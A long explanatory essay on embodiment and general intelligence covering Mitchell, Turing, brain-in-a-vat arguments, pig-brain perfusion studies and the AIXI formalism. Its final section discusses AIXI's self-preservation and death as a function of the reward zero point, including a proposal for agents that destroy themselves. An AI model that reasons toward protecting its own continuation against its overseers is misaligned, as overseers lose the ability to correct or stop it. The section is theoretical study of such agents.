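# Does general intelligence need a body? Embodiment, bodily limits and the idea of a "pure" machine intelligence

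## What the "pure intelligence" picture claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, rather than at one task such as chess or translation. Until recently, every candidate for general intelligence had a body. People think with brains that tire, in bodies that need food and sleep, and their moods and habits affect what they conclude. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of this is part of intelligence and how much merely accompanies it. The disagreement now has practical consequences, because engineers are building AI systems with no body in the ordinary sense, and many forecasts about such systems depend on what intelligence would be like without one.

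The pure intelligence picture is the view that general intelligence can exist without a body, emotions or bodily limits, and loses nothing as a result. The name comes from a critic of the view, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Her 2019 New York Times essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, describes the machine that writers on superintelligence seem to have in mind. It would combine the breadth and flexibility of a human mind with the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, without slow thought, emotions, irrational biases or a need for sleep. Mitchell suspects that such a machine is a myth. She believes, though she says she can't prove it, that many supposed defects of human thinking are inseparable from general intelligence, which evolved in large part so that people could live in groups.

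The essay's one worked argument comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not", because people's neurons do complex calculations all the time, yet nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to its own arithmetic circuits. This is a reason to doubt that such a machine would automatically keep every advantage of a computer. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of combining thought with those advantages, since a program could use a calculator, as a person who adds slowly can.

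Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes the same complaint in a list of four fallacies common among AI researchers, the last of which is "Intelligence is all in the brain". Her evidence is that the neural structures behind human reasoning have rich links to those that control sensing and movement, and that people describe abstract matters through physical metaphors. She concludes that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that it is "not at all clear" that anyone could separate its parts. The evidence supports this careful conclusion but nothing stronger, because facts about human brains show how evolution built one general intelligence, not that every other design would fail.

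### Turing's two routes and the symbol hypothesis

In his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing compared two ways to build a thinking machine, with a body and without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the passage in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. Turing imagined taking a whole man and replacing his parts with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled from a distance by an immense computer. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a "brain" more or less without a body, and suggested five fields for it: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

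Turing's reason was practical. He never argued that a body contributes nothing, and if anything he thought the opposite. He remarked that even the robot, with its eyes and wheels, would have no contact with food, sex or sport, so neither of his routes led to a machine with bodily needs.

Brooks credits the list of five fields with setting much of the early direction of AI. But he also reports that the paper was not published until 1970 and that many early researchers did not know it, so Turing may have foreseen that direction more than he caused it. His better-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing (1950) counted it an advantage that the test draws "a fairly sharp line" between a man's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial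 flesh.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, turned what had been a working convenience into an explicit hypothesis. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions and runs processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Such systems are closely related to general-purpose computers. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

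Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a human, will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" means behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Newell and Simon stressed that the hypothesis is empirical and could be false.

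If symbols and operations on them are "sufficient" for general intelligence, then a body isn't required, and arms and eyes are just one way of connecting expressions to objects. The definition does require some connection, because designation means affecting things or responding to them. It also takes the system's ends for granted and doesn't explain where they come from.

Neural networks later replaced symbolic programs in most of AI. Researchers dropped the idea that intelligence must consist in handling symbols, but kept the assumption that it doesn't need a body. Mitchell points out that neural network researchers have generally taken intelligence to arise from brain-like structure alone. She compares the deep networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat, kept alive outside a body and fed artificial signals.

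### How physical skill left the definition of AGI

Early ambitions for AI included manual work. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. In the Science article *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) argues that researchers narrowed the goal after learning from experience that it is much easier to make a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, now defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI defines it as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell reads "most" as excluding jobs that need physical intelligence.

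*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact definition, which requires a machine's thinking to be at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The paper builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results. It gives equal weight to ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The scale leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

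The human classification is wider. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of movement and psychomotor skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. Their reason fits some of these better than others. Two people with equally good hands may differ enormously in skill at the piano because they control their hands differently, so motor skill is distinct from the quality of an actuator. *AI Evaluation* (2014), by contrast, counts the control of sensors and actuators as part of AI and treats only matters such as their strength and energy consumption as merely physical. By that rule, catching a ball is partly cognitive. Even the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues kept include reaction time and the accuracy with which a system moves a virtual mouse.

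Where to draw the line is therefore partly a choice. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that it is a choice about values, since it reflects which tasks people think are worth counting. They note that *Levels of AGI*, a prominent framework by Morris and colleagues, excludes physical tasks without explanation, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee. According to *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a system could score 95% on a test limited to cognitive tasks and still lack motor control, touch feedback or the ability to navigate the real world.

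None of these definitions can settle whether a mind needs a body. A tester can choose not to count motor skill, but a system might still need a body to acquire the abilities that are counted. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence, and they attribute the demand for a body to anthropocentric bias. They cite, among other examples, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

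Two readers objected to the article in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' report on it. Daniel Story observed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then calls it bias to include human motor control. Will Conner replied that Hawking was an embodied human being, and that the serious argument for embodiment concerns feedback from one's environment, not just the ability to move. Conner's objection seems right, because Hawking's case shows that a grown man can lose most of his movement and keep his intelligence, but provides very little evidence about a mind that never had a body to learn with.

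### Four claims about the body

The main opposition to the picture is embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on the body as well as the brain or program. Situated cognition is the related view that thinking relies on the immediate surroundings and cannot be understood apart from them. For its defenders, a simple example is a person doing a long sum on paper.

"Depends" can mean two things in these definitions. The dependence is causal if the body helps to produce thinking, and constitutive if the body is part of what thinking is. For example, a violinist's concert depends causally on her old teacher, who doesn't have to be there, and constitutively on the strokes of her bow, without which there is no concert. If thinking's dependence on the body is only causal, a machine might get the same help from another source, such as a very large stock of text. If it is constitutive,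 a substitute would have to do what the body does, and so would begin to resemble a body.

The pure intelligence picture also runs together four claims that can come apart:

- Thinking needs no body. Reasoning, planning and remembering can go on in a brain or a program alone, with senses and limbs as input and output.
- Concepts need no body. A system can grasp what "heavy" means without ever having lifted anything. The issue here is grounding, the link between a symbol or concept and the things in the world that it is about.
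- Having goals needs no body. A designer can supply a goal from outside, and the system can pursue it without hunger, pain or fear.
- Keeping goals sensible needs no body. Whatever stops a person from pursuing one aim to the ruin of everything else could work equally well in a machine that has no bodily needs.

A critic might accept the claim about thinking but reject the one about concepts, holding that a program reasons and that its words are empty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is confident that a machine could think and have goals without anything like human needs. His paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the Earth to make paperclips, is a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals. It doesn't follow that sensible goals come from a body. Mitchell disputes the picture on all these points, and also holds that greater intelligence would itself temper a machine's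 goals. Evidence about one claim is rarely evidence about the next. Hawking still needed food and sleep, for example, so his case doesn't show where goals come from.

Arguments about goals usually use a simple model of an agent as an optimiser, a system that picks whichever action it expects to score best on an objective. The objective is a quantity the system tries to maximise or minimise. Mitchell observes that AI researchers often define intelligence itself in these terms, for instance as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Her examples are AlphaGo, which its designers trained to win at the board game Go, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word. However, a system produced by optimisation is not necessarily an optimiser itself. Training adjusts GPT-4 to improve its predictions, but the finished model may simply predict, without choosing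 actions that would make its later predictions better.

The "pure intelligence" picture makes two separate claims, that general intelligence is possible without a body and that it is better without one. A single working example would prove the first, but it wouldn't show whether the same system would have learned faster, or behaved more steadily, with a body. Mitchell's essay disputes both claims. When she doubts that there could be a superintelligence without humanlike limitations, she is mostly attacking the idea that a mind would be better without them. When she writes that general intelligence "can't be isolated" from its apparent shortcomings, she is denying that a pure intelligence is possible at all. If Chen and colleagues are right about current systems, general intelligence can exist in a machine with no body of its own. Such a machine may still not be pure in Mitchell's sense, because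 it learned from the writing of people who have bodies, emotions and biases, and it may have picked up some of their habits.

### Needs, limits and restrictions

"Free of bodily constraints" is also vague, because at least three kinds of constraint affect what an agent does. A cook making dinner for guests, for example, gets hungry, has only one oven, and must not burn the house down.

Her hunger comes from a need, a state that an agent must maintain whatever else it is doing. It gives her a goal that nobody assigned, and the goal goes away for a while once she has eaten. The single oven is a limit, a finite resource available to an agent. It gives her no new goal, but it forces her to decide whether the bread or the meat goes in first. The rule about the house is a restriction, an outcome that her objective forbids or penalises. It removes some ways of making dinner and leaves her free to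 choose among the rest.

One of these can change without the others changing. A second oven would ease the limit but leave the cook just as hungry. A robot cook would have no hunger, but it would still have a limited number of ovens. It would spare the house only if its designers had included that in its objective or if another of its goals required a house. The human cook hardly needs the rule, because she doesn't want to die in a fire and may need the house to sleep in.

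Mitchell's list of what the imagined machine lacks includes a need (sleep), a limit (slowness of thought), and emotions and biases, which don't fit neatly into either category. A machine could plausibly do without sleep, but any physical machine will have limits, although they may be much looser than a person's. Newell and Simon allowed for "some limits of speed and complexity" when they defined general intelligent action.

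## The brain in a vat and what the vat must supply

The brain in a vat is a simple way to imagine a mind without a body. In the usual story, surgeons wire the nerve endings of a woman's brain to a supercomputer, which sends the same electrical signals her eyes, ears and skin used to send, and she notices no change. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) treat this as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a story that produces a conviction without arguing for it. The conviction here is that a working brain, given the right support, is enough for a mental life. How much of a role this leaves for the body depends on what the support has to include, which most versions of the story leave out.

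### Putnam on what a vat brain's words refer to

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the vat to argue about meaning in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He wanted to answer the sceptic who claims that, for all we know, we might be brains in vats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, his main premise was a "causal constraint" on reference, that a word refers to an object only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way.

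Suppose a brain has spent its whole existence in a vat. It uses the word "tree" when the computer sends it certain signals, but no tree has ever played a part in that use. By Putnam's premise, the word doesn't refer to trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that the same goes for its words "brain" and "vat". So when this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about real brains or real vats, and it can't state the truth about its own situation. We can think about vats, so Putnam concluded that we are not brains of that kind.

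Many philosophers have objected to the last step. If the meaning of a word depends on causes outside the speaker, she seems unable to know what her own words mean, including whether her "vat" refers to vats. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) defends causal theories of reference in general against this objection, but concludes that Putnam can't escape it because of how he argued for his theory.

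Even if Putnam was right, he showed only that a lifelong vat brain would lack certain concepts. It might still reason perfectly well with the ones it had. Some philosophers reply that its beliefs would be true of its artificial surroundings, and David Chalmers has gone further and imagined "pure thinkers", which think without any senses. The lifelong vat brain lacks contact with trees. A body is one way to provide that contact, and a camera that showed it real trees might be another. A brain that surgeons removed from an adult yesterday would not have this problem, because that person learned the word "tree" in the ordinary way.

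### Dennett's distant body

Dennett's own version keeps the body but moves it a long way from the brain. In the story *Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978), he agrees to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma, whose radiation harms only brain tissue. Surgeons therefore leave his brain in a vat in Houston. They fit a pair of tiny radios to every nerve they cut, one at the brain's end and one in the empty skull, and assure him that this merely stretches the nerves.

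When he stands in front of the vat and looks at his brain, he can't believe that he is in there, looking back at his body. He seems to be wherever his eyes and hands are. Later the radios fail one by one, and he goes deaf, loses his voice and goes blind. When the last link breaks, he suddenly seems to be in Houston, without a body, and he spends the next few minutes working out a proof that the soul is immaterial. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a brain could do this, but it helps to separate where thinking happens from where an agent perceives and acts. The same separation applies to a program that runs in a data centre and controls a robot elsewhere.

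Dennett's story suggests that a vat would have to exchange signals with the body without much delay. In the story, he can no longer follow a moving object with his eyes when his brain is more than a few miles from his body. That distance is too short to cause the problem, because a radio signal covers five miles in about three hundredths of a millisecond, far too little to disturb a nervous system. But a much longer distance would cause it. If his body were on the Moon and his brain on Earth, he would wait more than two and a half seconds to feel the result of moving a finger, and he couldn't catch a ball.

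Dennett can also drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, because his body absorbs the alcohol but his brain has a separate blood supply. For the same reason, the aspirin he swallows never reaches his brain, and he has to ask Houston to give his brain codeine. The surgeons had promised that no information would be lost, but they reconnected only the nerves. Chemicals in the blood also carry information between body and brain, and the surgery cut that channel completely. Dennett partly notices this when he panics in the vat and feels no rush of adrenaline or pounding heart.

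### The specification

Cosmelli and Thompson set out what an engineer would have to build. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. It therefore needs a steady flow of blood, or a substitute that carries oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins. It also needs to float in a fluid that carries away its waste.

A vat would have to vary the brain's blood supply, because demand differs between regions and changes from moment to moment. When a group of neurons becomes more active, nearby vessels bring it more blood. The brain also adjusts how much glucose the blood contains. When it needs more, it prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline. The pancreas releases less insulin, so muscle and fat take up less glucose and more stays in the blood. Cortisol also acts on receptors in the brain, which helps regulate its own release.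 A vat would need these glands and tissues, or machines that do the same work.

The sensory signals are at least as hard to supply. To replace an eye, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in a pattern that matched the scene. Whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes, the computer controlling the device would have to receive that command and change the pattern to match. The computer couldn't store every scene in advance, because the number of possible sequences of movement grows too quickly, and Dennett has argued that even the fastest computer couldn't work out the scenes as they were needed.

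Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, build an argument on this specification. The brain generates most of its own activity, so its life support must respond to that activity at every instant, without waiting for an outside operator to judge what the brain needs. The brain must in turn regulate the life support. The sensory devices must follow the brain's movements without upsetting the chemical balance that keeps it alive. The best and probably only way to meet these demands is to give the brain real artificial sense organs and limbs that it controls. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body as equipment that maintains itself and controls its own dealings with the outside world, whatever its material, so they conclude that the brain in a vat is "an embodied agent in the world". They offer this as a null hypothesis, a position to hold until someone shows it to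 be false.

### Does the argument show that a mind needs a body?

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is about why a creature is conscious at all, which is a different question from whether it is intelligent. If they are right, a machine with no living body has no experience, but it might still prove theorems or plan a journey.

Even on consciousness, Thompson and Cosmelli have opponents. Jesse Prinz points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with what a person experiences, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such findings explain why someone already awake has one experience rather than another, but not why she is conscious at all. They think the parts of the brain that matter for being conscious at all are heavily involved in regulating the body. This is a fair answer to Prinz, but it doesn't show that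 anything outside the brain does more than keep those parts working, so both sides still lack evidence.

Andy Clark suggests that experience may depend on neural events timed to within milliseconds, and that the rest of the body is too slow to take part in them. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light passes through the eye's lens much faster than neurons can coordinate a response to it. Clark's point still seems to hold for movement, because turning the eyes takes tens of milliseconds.

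Thompson and Cosmelli disagree most deeply with Ned Block, who holds that the body only causes experience and that the brain alone constitutes it. In his view, if the right brain state came about, even by a chance collision of particles, the experience would occur. Thompson and Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without a body, which they say isn't digesting. But a stomach in a laboratory could break down food if someone put food and acid into it. The comparison suggests that an organ needs something to work on, which Block can accept. Thompson and Cosmelli also grant that brain states might determine experience even if nobody could ever separate a brain from its body in practice. They conclude that a good *explanation* of consciousness must include the body, which is a weaker claim than that the body is part of thinking or experience itself.

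Much of the specification also concerns neurons rather than minds. Brain tissue needs glucose, whereas a computer needs electricity and cooling. The feedback loop does seem to be a general requirement, since an agent can perceive and act normally only if the signals it receives depend on what it has just done. But the argument doesn't show that a loop through a simulated world would fail. Thompson and Cosmelli insist on real limbs because a perfect simulation is too hard to compute, but the simulation has to be perfect only if the brain's experience is to match that of its twin in a body. A brain in a crude simulation, with blurry trees and a clumsy hand, would notice the difference but might still be able to think. Thompson and Cosmelli regard it as an open question whether a less exact match would be enough for some kind of consciousness.

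### Pig brains on machines

Experiments on pigs test the life-support part of the specification. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues restored some functions in pig brains that had gone without circulation for four hours after death. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* describes how they removed each brain from the skull and used a system called BrainEx to pump fluid through it in pulses for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens the machine to an artificial lung combined with a dialysis machine. The fluid carried oxygen on haemoglobin but contained no blood cells, and it included drugs to protect brain cells from dying.

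The treatment preserved the structure of the brains and reduced cell death. Blood vessels responded again, cells resumed their metabolism, and the researchers detected activity at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, in a few cells they tested separately. But the brains showed no coordinated electrical activity across the cortex, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out any return of consciousness. The brains had already gone four hours without oxygen, which could easily explain the missing activity, so the result doesn't show that such activity requires a body.

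*Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes a later experiment, in which a system pumped a fluid based on whole blood through isolated pig brains at 37 °C and, in some runs, through a liver as well. The researchers used 20 pigs to develop the method and 27 more for the formal experiments. Over ten minutes they raised the arterial pressure from 60 to 90–95 millimetres of mercury, which brought the flow in one of the brain's main arteries close to its level before surgery. The main finding was that a liver helped to preserve both neurons and electrical activity in the cortex.

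This partly supports Thompson and Cosmelli. A liver provides something useful that a pump and an oxygen supply don't, and other organs may too. But adding a liver that shares only a blood circuit with the brain improves the life support without creating an agent with senses and limbs.

The liver experiment also counts against their claim that the equipment must regulate itself without an outside operator. The researchers chose the temperature and the target pressures, and the brain's own vessels can finely adjust blood flow. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, also report sustaining brain function while a machine controlled the circulation. Experiments like these run for a limited time, and a brain kept in a vat for years might need far more of what a body does, but so far there is no sign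 in them that it would need to move around.

### Are AI systems brains in vats?

Mitchell compares neural networks to a brain in a vat because she sees them as passive. In her description, they take in data and put out instructions without interacting with the world through any kind of body. The comparison fits some AI systems better than others, because they differ widely in what they take in and what their outputs change.

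The comparison is closest for a large language model that handles only text, but during its basic training such a model has less influence on its input than the brain in the vat does. The brain's motor signals change what the computer sends it next. The model predicts the next word of a text that somebody has already written, so its predictions don't change the text that follows. Once people start using the model, there is a loop of sorts, because each word it produces becomes part of its input and the user's next message depends on its answer. The user still does all the looking and touching. But people who had seen trees wrote the model's training text about trees, so there is at least an indirect causal path from trees to its use of the word. Putnam's lifelong vat brain has no such path.

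A tool-using agent is a language model that can also run programs, search the web or edit files. It resembles a brain in a vat only in that it has no body of its own. It is not passive, because what it reads next depends on what it just did. For example, it can change a line in a program, run the program to see whether it works, and try again. Its surroundings are limited to files and websites, but nobody has faked them for it, and if it deletes the wrong folder, a person loses her work.

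A robot controller receives camera images and joint readings and sends commands to motors. Each movement changes the next image. The comparison with a brain in a vat nearly fails here. Mitchell recognised this when she made the comparison in 2021, and excepted robots and self-driving cars because they have a physical presence, though she added that the feedback they received was still quite limited. If the controller runs on a distant computer, its situation is very like that of Dennett's brain in Houston, including the delay in signals.

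Bruiger (2018) argues in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that a robot isn't embodied. He describes the idea of attaching sensors and motors to a ready-made mind as the modern brain in a vat. He takes embodiment to be a history of relations with an environment, shaped by natural selection, and a body to be a system that maintains and reproduces itself. A robot has neither the history nor the self-maintenance. Requiring a history seems too strong, because an exact copy of a human being assembled atom by atom would have no evolutionary past, but it would be odd to say that it had no body.

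Self-maintenance, which is half of Thompson and Cosmelli's definition, is a better dividing line. The usual robot controller meets their condition about senses and movement but not the one about staying alive, since people supply its power and repair its parts. This may matter for feeling, which the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces to the brain's regulation of the body, but it matters less for calculation. An engineer can stop a program, store its state and restart it a week later from the same step, whereas neurons begin to die soon after their blood supply stops. Programs therefore have no real equivalent of the close dependence between tissue and supply on which Thompson and Cosmelli's argument relies.

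Agents and robots also lack a protection that the brain in the vat has. The world can affect that brain only through its wires. Similarly, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, interacts with its environment only through inputs and outputs. But a real agent with enough access can delete the files it runs on, and a robot can damage its own computer by driving into a pond.

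## The bodiless agent in mathematics

The best-known mathematical theory of general intelligence consists of a measure of intelligence and an ideal agent, AIXI, that would score highest on it. The theory treats an agent as a rule for choosing actions and leaves out the machine that follows the rule, so an agent can't wreck its own computer as the robot in the pond does. The theory's flaws matter because it is the most exact version of the pure intelligence picture.

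### A score for any agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into the phrase Mitchell quotes, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined each part mathematically.

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each possible action after a given history. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent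 player will notice after a while and change her guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal is part of the environment.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.

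The factor 2<sup>−K</sup> halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. If one environment needed 3 bits and another needed 10, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in the simple environment would add about 0.06 to its score, while a perfect performance in the complex one would add less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The weighting gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, a very low score because chess is a complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher.

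The definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so a human pushing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent. In that respect the definition is neutral about bodies. It also requires more than passive thought, because the agent must act and learn from the results. But the agent is only the rule for choosing actions, so anything else, including a body, has to belong to the environment. Two robots running the same program therefore have the same universal intelligence, even if only one of them is waterproof.

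No program can calculate the score exactly, because none can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, investigated whether an approximation could serve as a practical test.

### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step k, when it will act until step m:

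$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it is a hypothesis about the world. AIXI keeps every program that reproduces the agent's history so far and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus the program's length. It then adds up the rewards in each possible future and multiplies the total by the combined weight of the programs that predict that future. Finally, it works back from the last step to the present, taking an average wherever the environment moves and the best option wherever the agent moves.

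For example, suppose that AIXI has pressed the left button five times and earned a reward each time. A 10-bit program that always rewards pressing the left button fits this history, and so does a 13-bit program that moves the reward to the right button at the sixth press. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if these were the only candidates, AIXI would put the chance of a reward at 8/9 for left and 1/9 for right, and would press left. AIXI actually considers all the programs that fit the history, and there are infinitely many.

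This model leaves out the body in two ways. First, it puts no limits on computation. The environment pauses while the agent works through every program, and the formula ignores the time, memory and electricity that real designers have to plan around. AIXI is not computable, so no physical machine could run it. Second, nothing in the world can alter or interrupt AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, whereas even a brain in a vat needs a supply of glucose. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the policy as fixed and "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

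Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like this dualistic. They compare it to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on. It has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

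### The anvil problem

Suppose a computer could run AIXI after all, and an anvil hangs above it. One of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that returns a blank screen and no reward once the anvil has fallen, so AIXI can expect the fall to be bad for it. But in that hypothesis AIXI is still present, receiving the blank screen and choosing what to do next. It cannot represent the fall as the end of its choosing, because it chooses through the "max" operations, which are outside every program q. Writers on AI safety call this the anvil problem.

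The error is clearer if the anvil only dents the computer, which then picks its actions at random. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every later step, so AIXI evaluates the dent assuming it will go on choosing perfectly. It may therefore accept the dent for a tiny reward. Under some of AIXI's hypotheses, its controls stop working after the dent, and it would avoid the anvil if those hypotheses had enough weight. But it would then be treating damage to its own reasoning as a fault in the equipment it operates, and it might have little evidence for such a fault before the first accident.

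AIXI has a related problem with other agents. It can't consider a world that contains an exact copy of itself, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

### Death and the zero point

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found something like death in AIXI's mathematics. Some of the programs in AIXI's sum stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, say 0.5 for a green light and 0.3 for a red one. They interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no further observations takes no further actions.

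When AIXI calculates the value of an action, the missing outcomes add nothing. It therefore behaves as if death were a state that gave a reward of exactly 0 forever, although nobody has specified such a reward. An agent that expects ten more steps at 0.4 each expects a total of 4, so it does better to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step worth −0.6 and the total −6, but death is still worth 0, so the agent does better to die at once. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally does not change what an agent should do, but it does here because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from.

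Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start, avoids any action that would certainly kill it if all rewards are positive or zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest that designers could use the second case as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, though they add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. The result shows that AIXI does not need to survive in the way that a cook, who has a body, needs to eat, because whether it protects itself depends on where its designer set the zero point of the reward scale.

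AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving a danger leads it to underestimate that danger. Suppose that every step carries a 1% risk of death, and that AIXI compares this true hypothesis with a second that is identical except that the agent never dies. The chance of surviving a hundred steps is about 37% on the first hypothesis and 100% on the second, so after a hundred steps the odds have shifted by a factor of 2.7 in favour of the second. After a thousand steps the factor is about 23,000. Only AIXI's own death could shift the odds back, and it can't learn from that. Watching other machines die doesn't help, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about other machines. AIXI may go on believing that a cliff would kill it if it always keeps away, because it becomes confident only by taking risks and surviving them.

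Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent can walk into a fatal trap. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says it. They hold that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, because the player had no way of knowing this would happen. That seems right for a single surprise. AIXI's mistake is worse, because the longer it is exposed to a real risk, the more certain it becomes that the risk doesn't exist.

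### The choice of reference machine

Both the measure and AIXI depend on the lengths of programs, which vary with the language the programs are written in. Fixing the language requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. *Universal Intelligence* treats this choice as almost harmless. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator is added to the front of it, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K. This defence works well for an agent that only predicts, because changing machines can increase its total number of mistakes by only a limited amount.

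Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the defence doesn't extend to AIXI, because AIXI also acts and may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. They pick any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, and construct a reference machine on which a particular world has a very short program. This world looks normal as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent breaks it. If following the rule can be expected to bring more than, say, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the construction gives the punishing world so much weight that AIXI expects less than 0.01 from breaking the rule. AIXI therefore obeys, and since obeying produces no evidence against the punishing world, it never learns that breaking the rule would go unpunished.

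If AIXI has to predict a string of zeros and ones and the rule gets only every third digit right, it will follow the rule and score one third, when it could have scored a half by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad choice, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computation, from acting at all.

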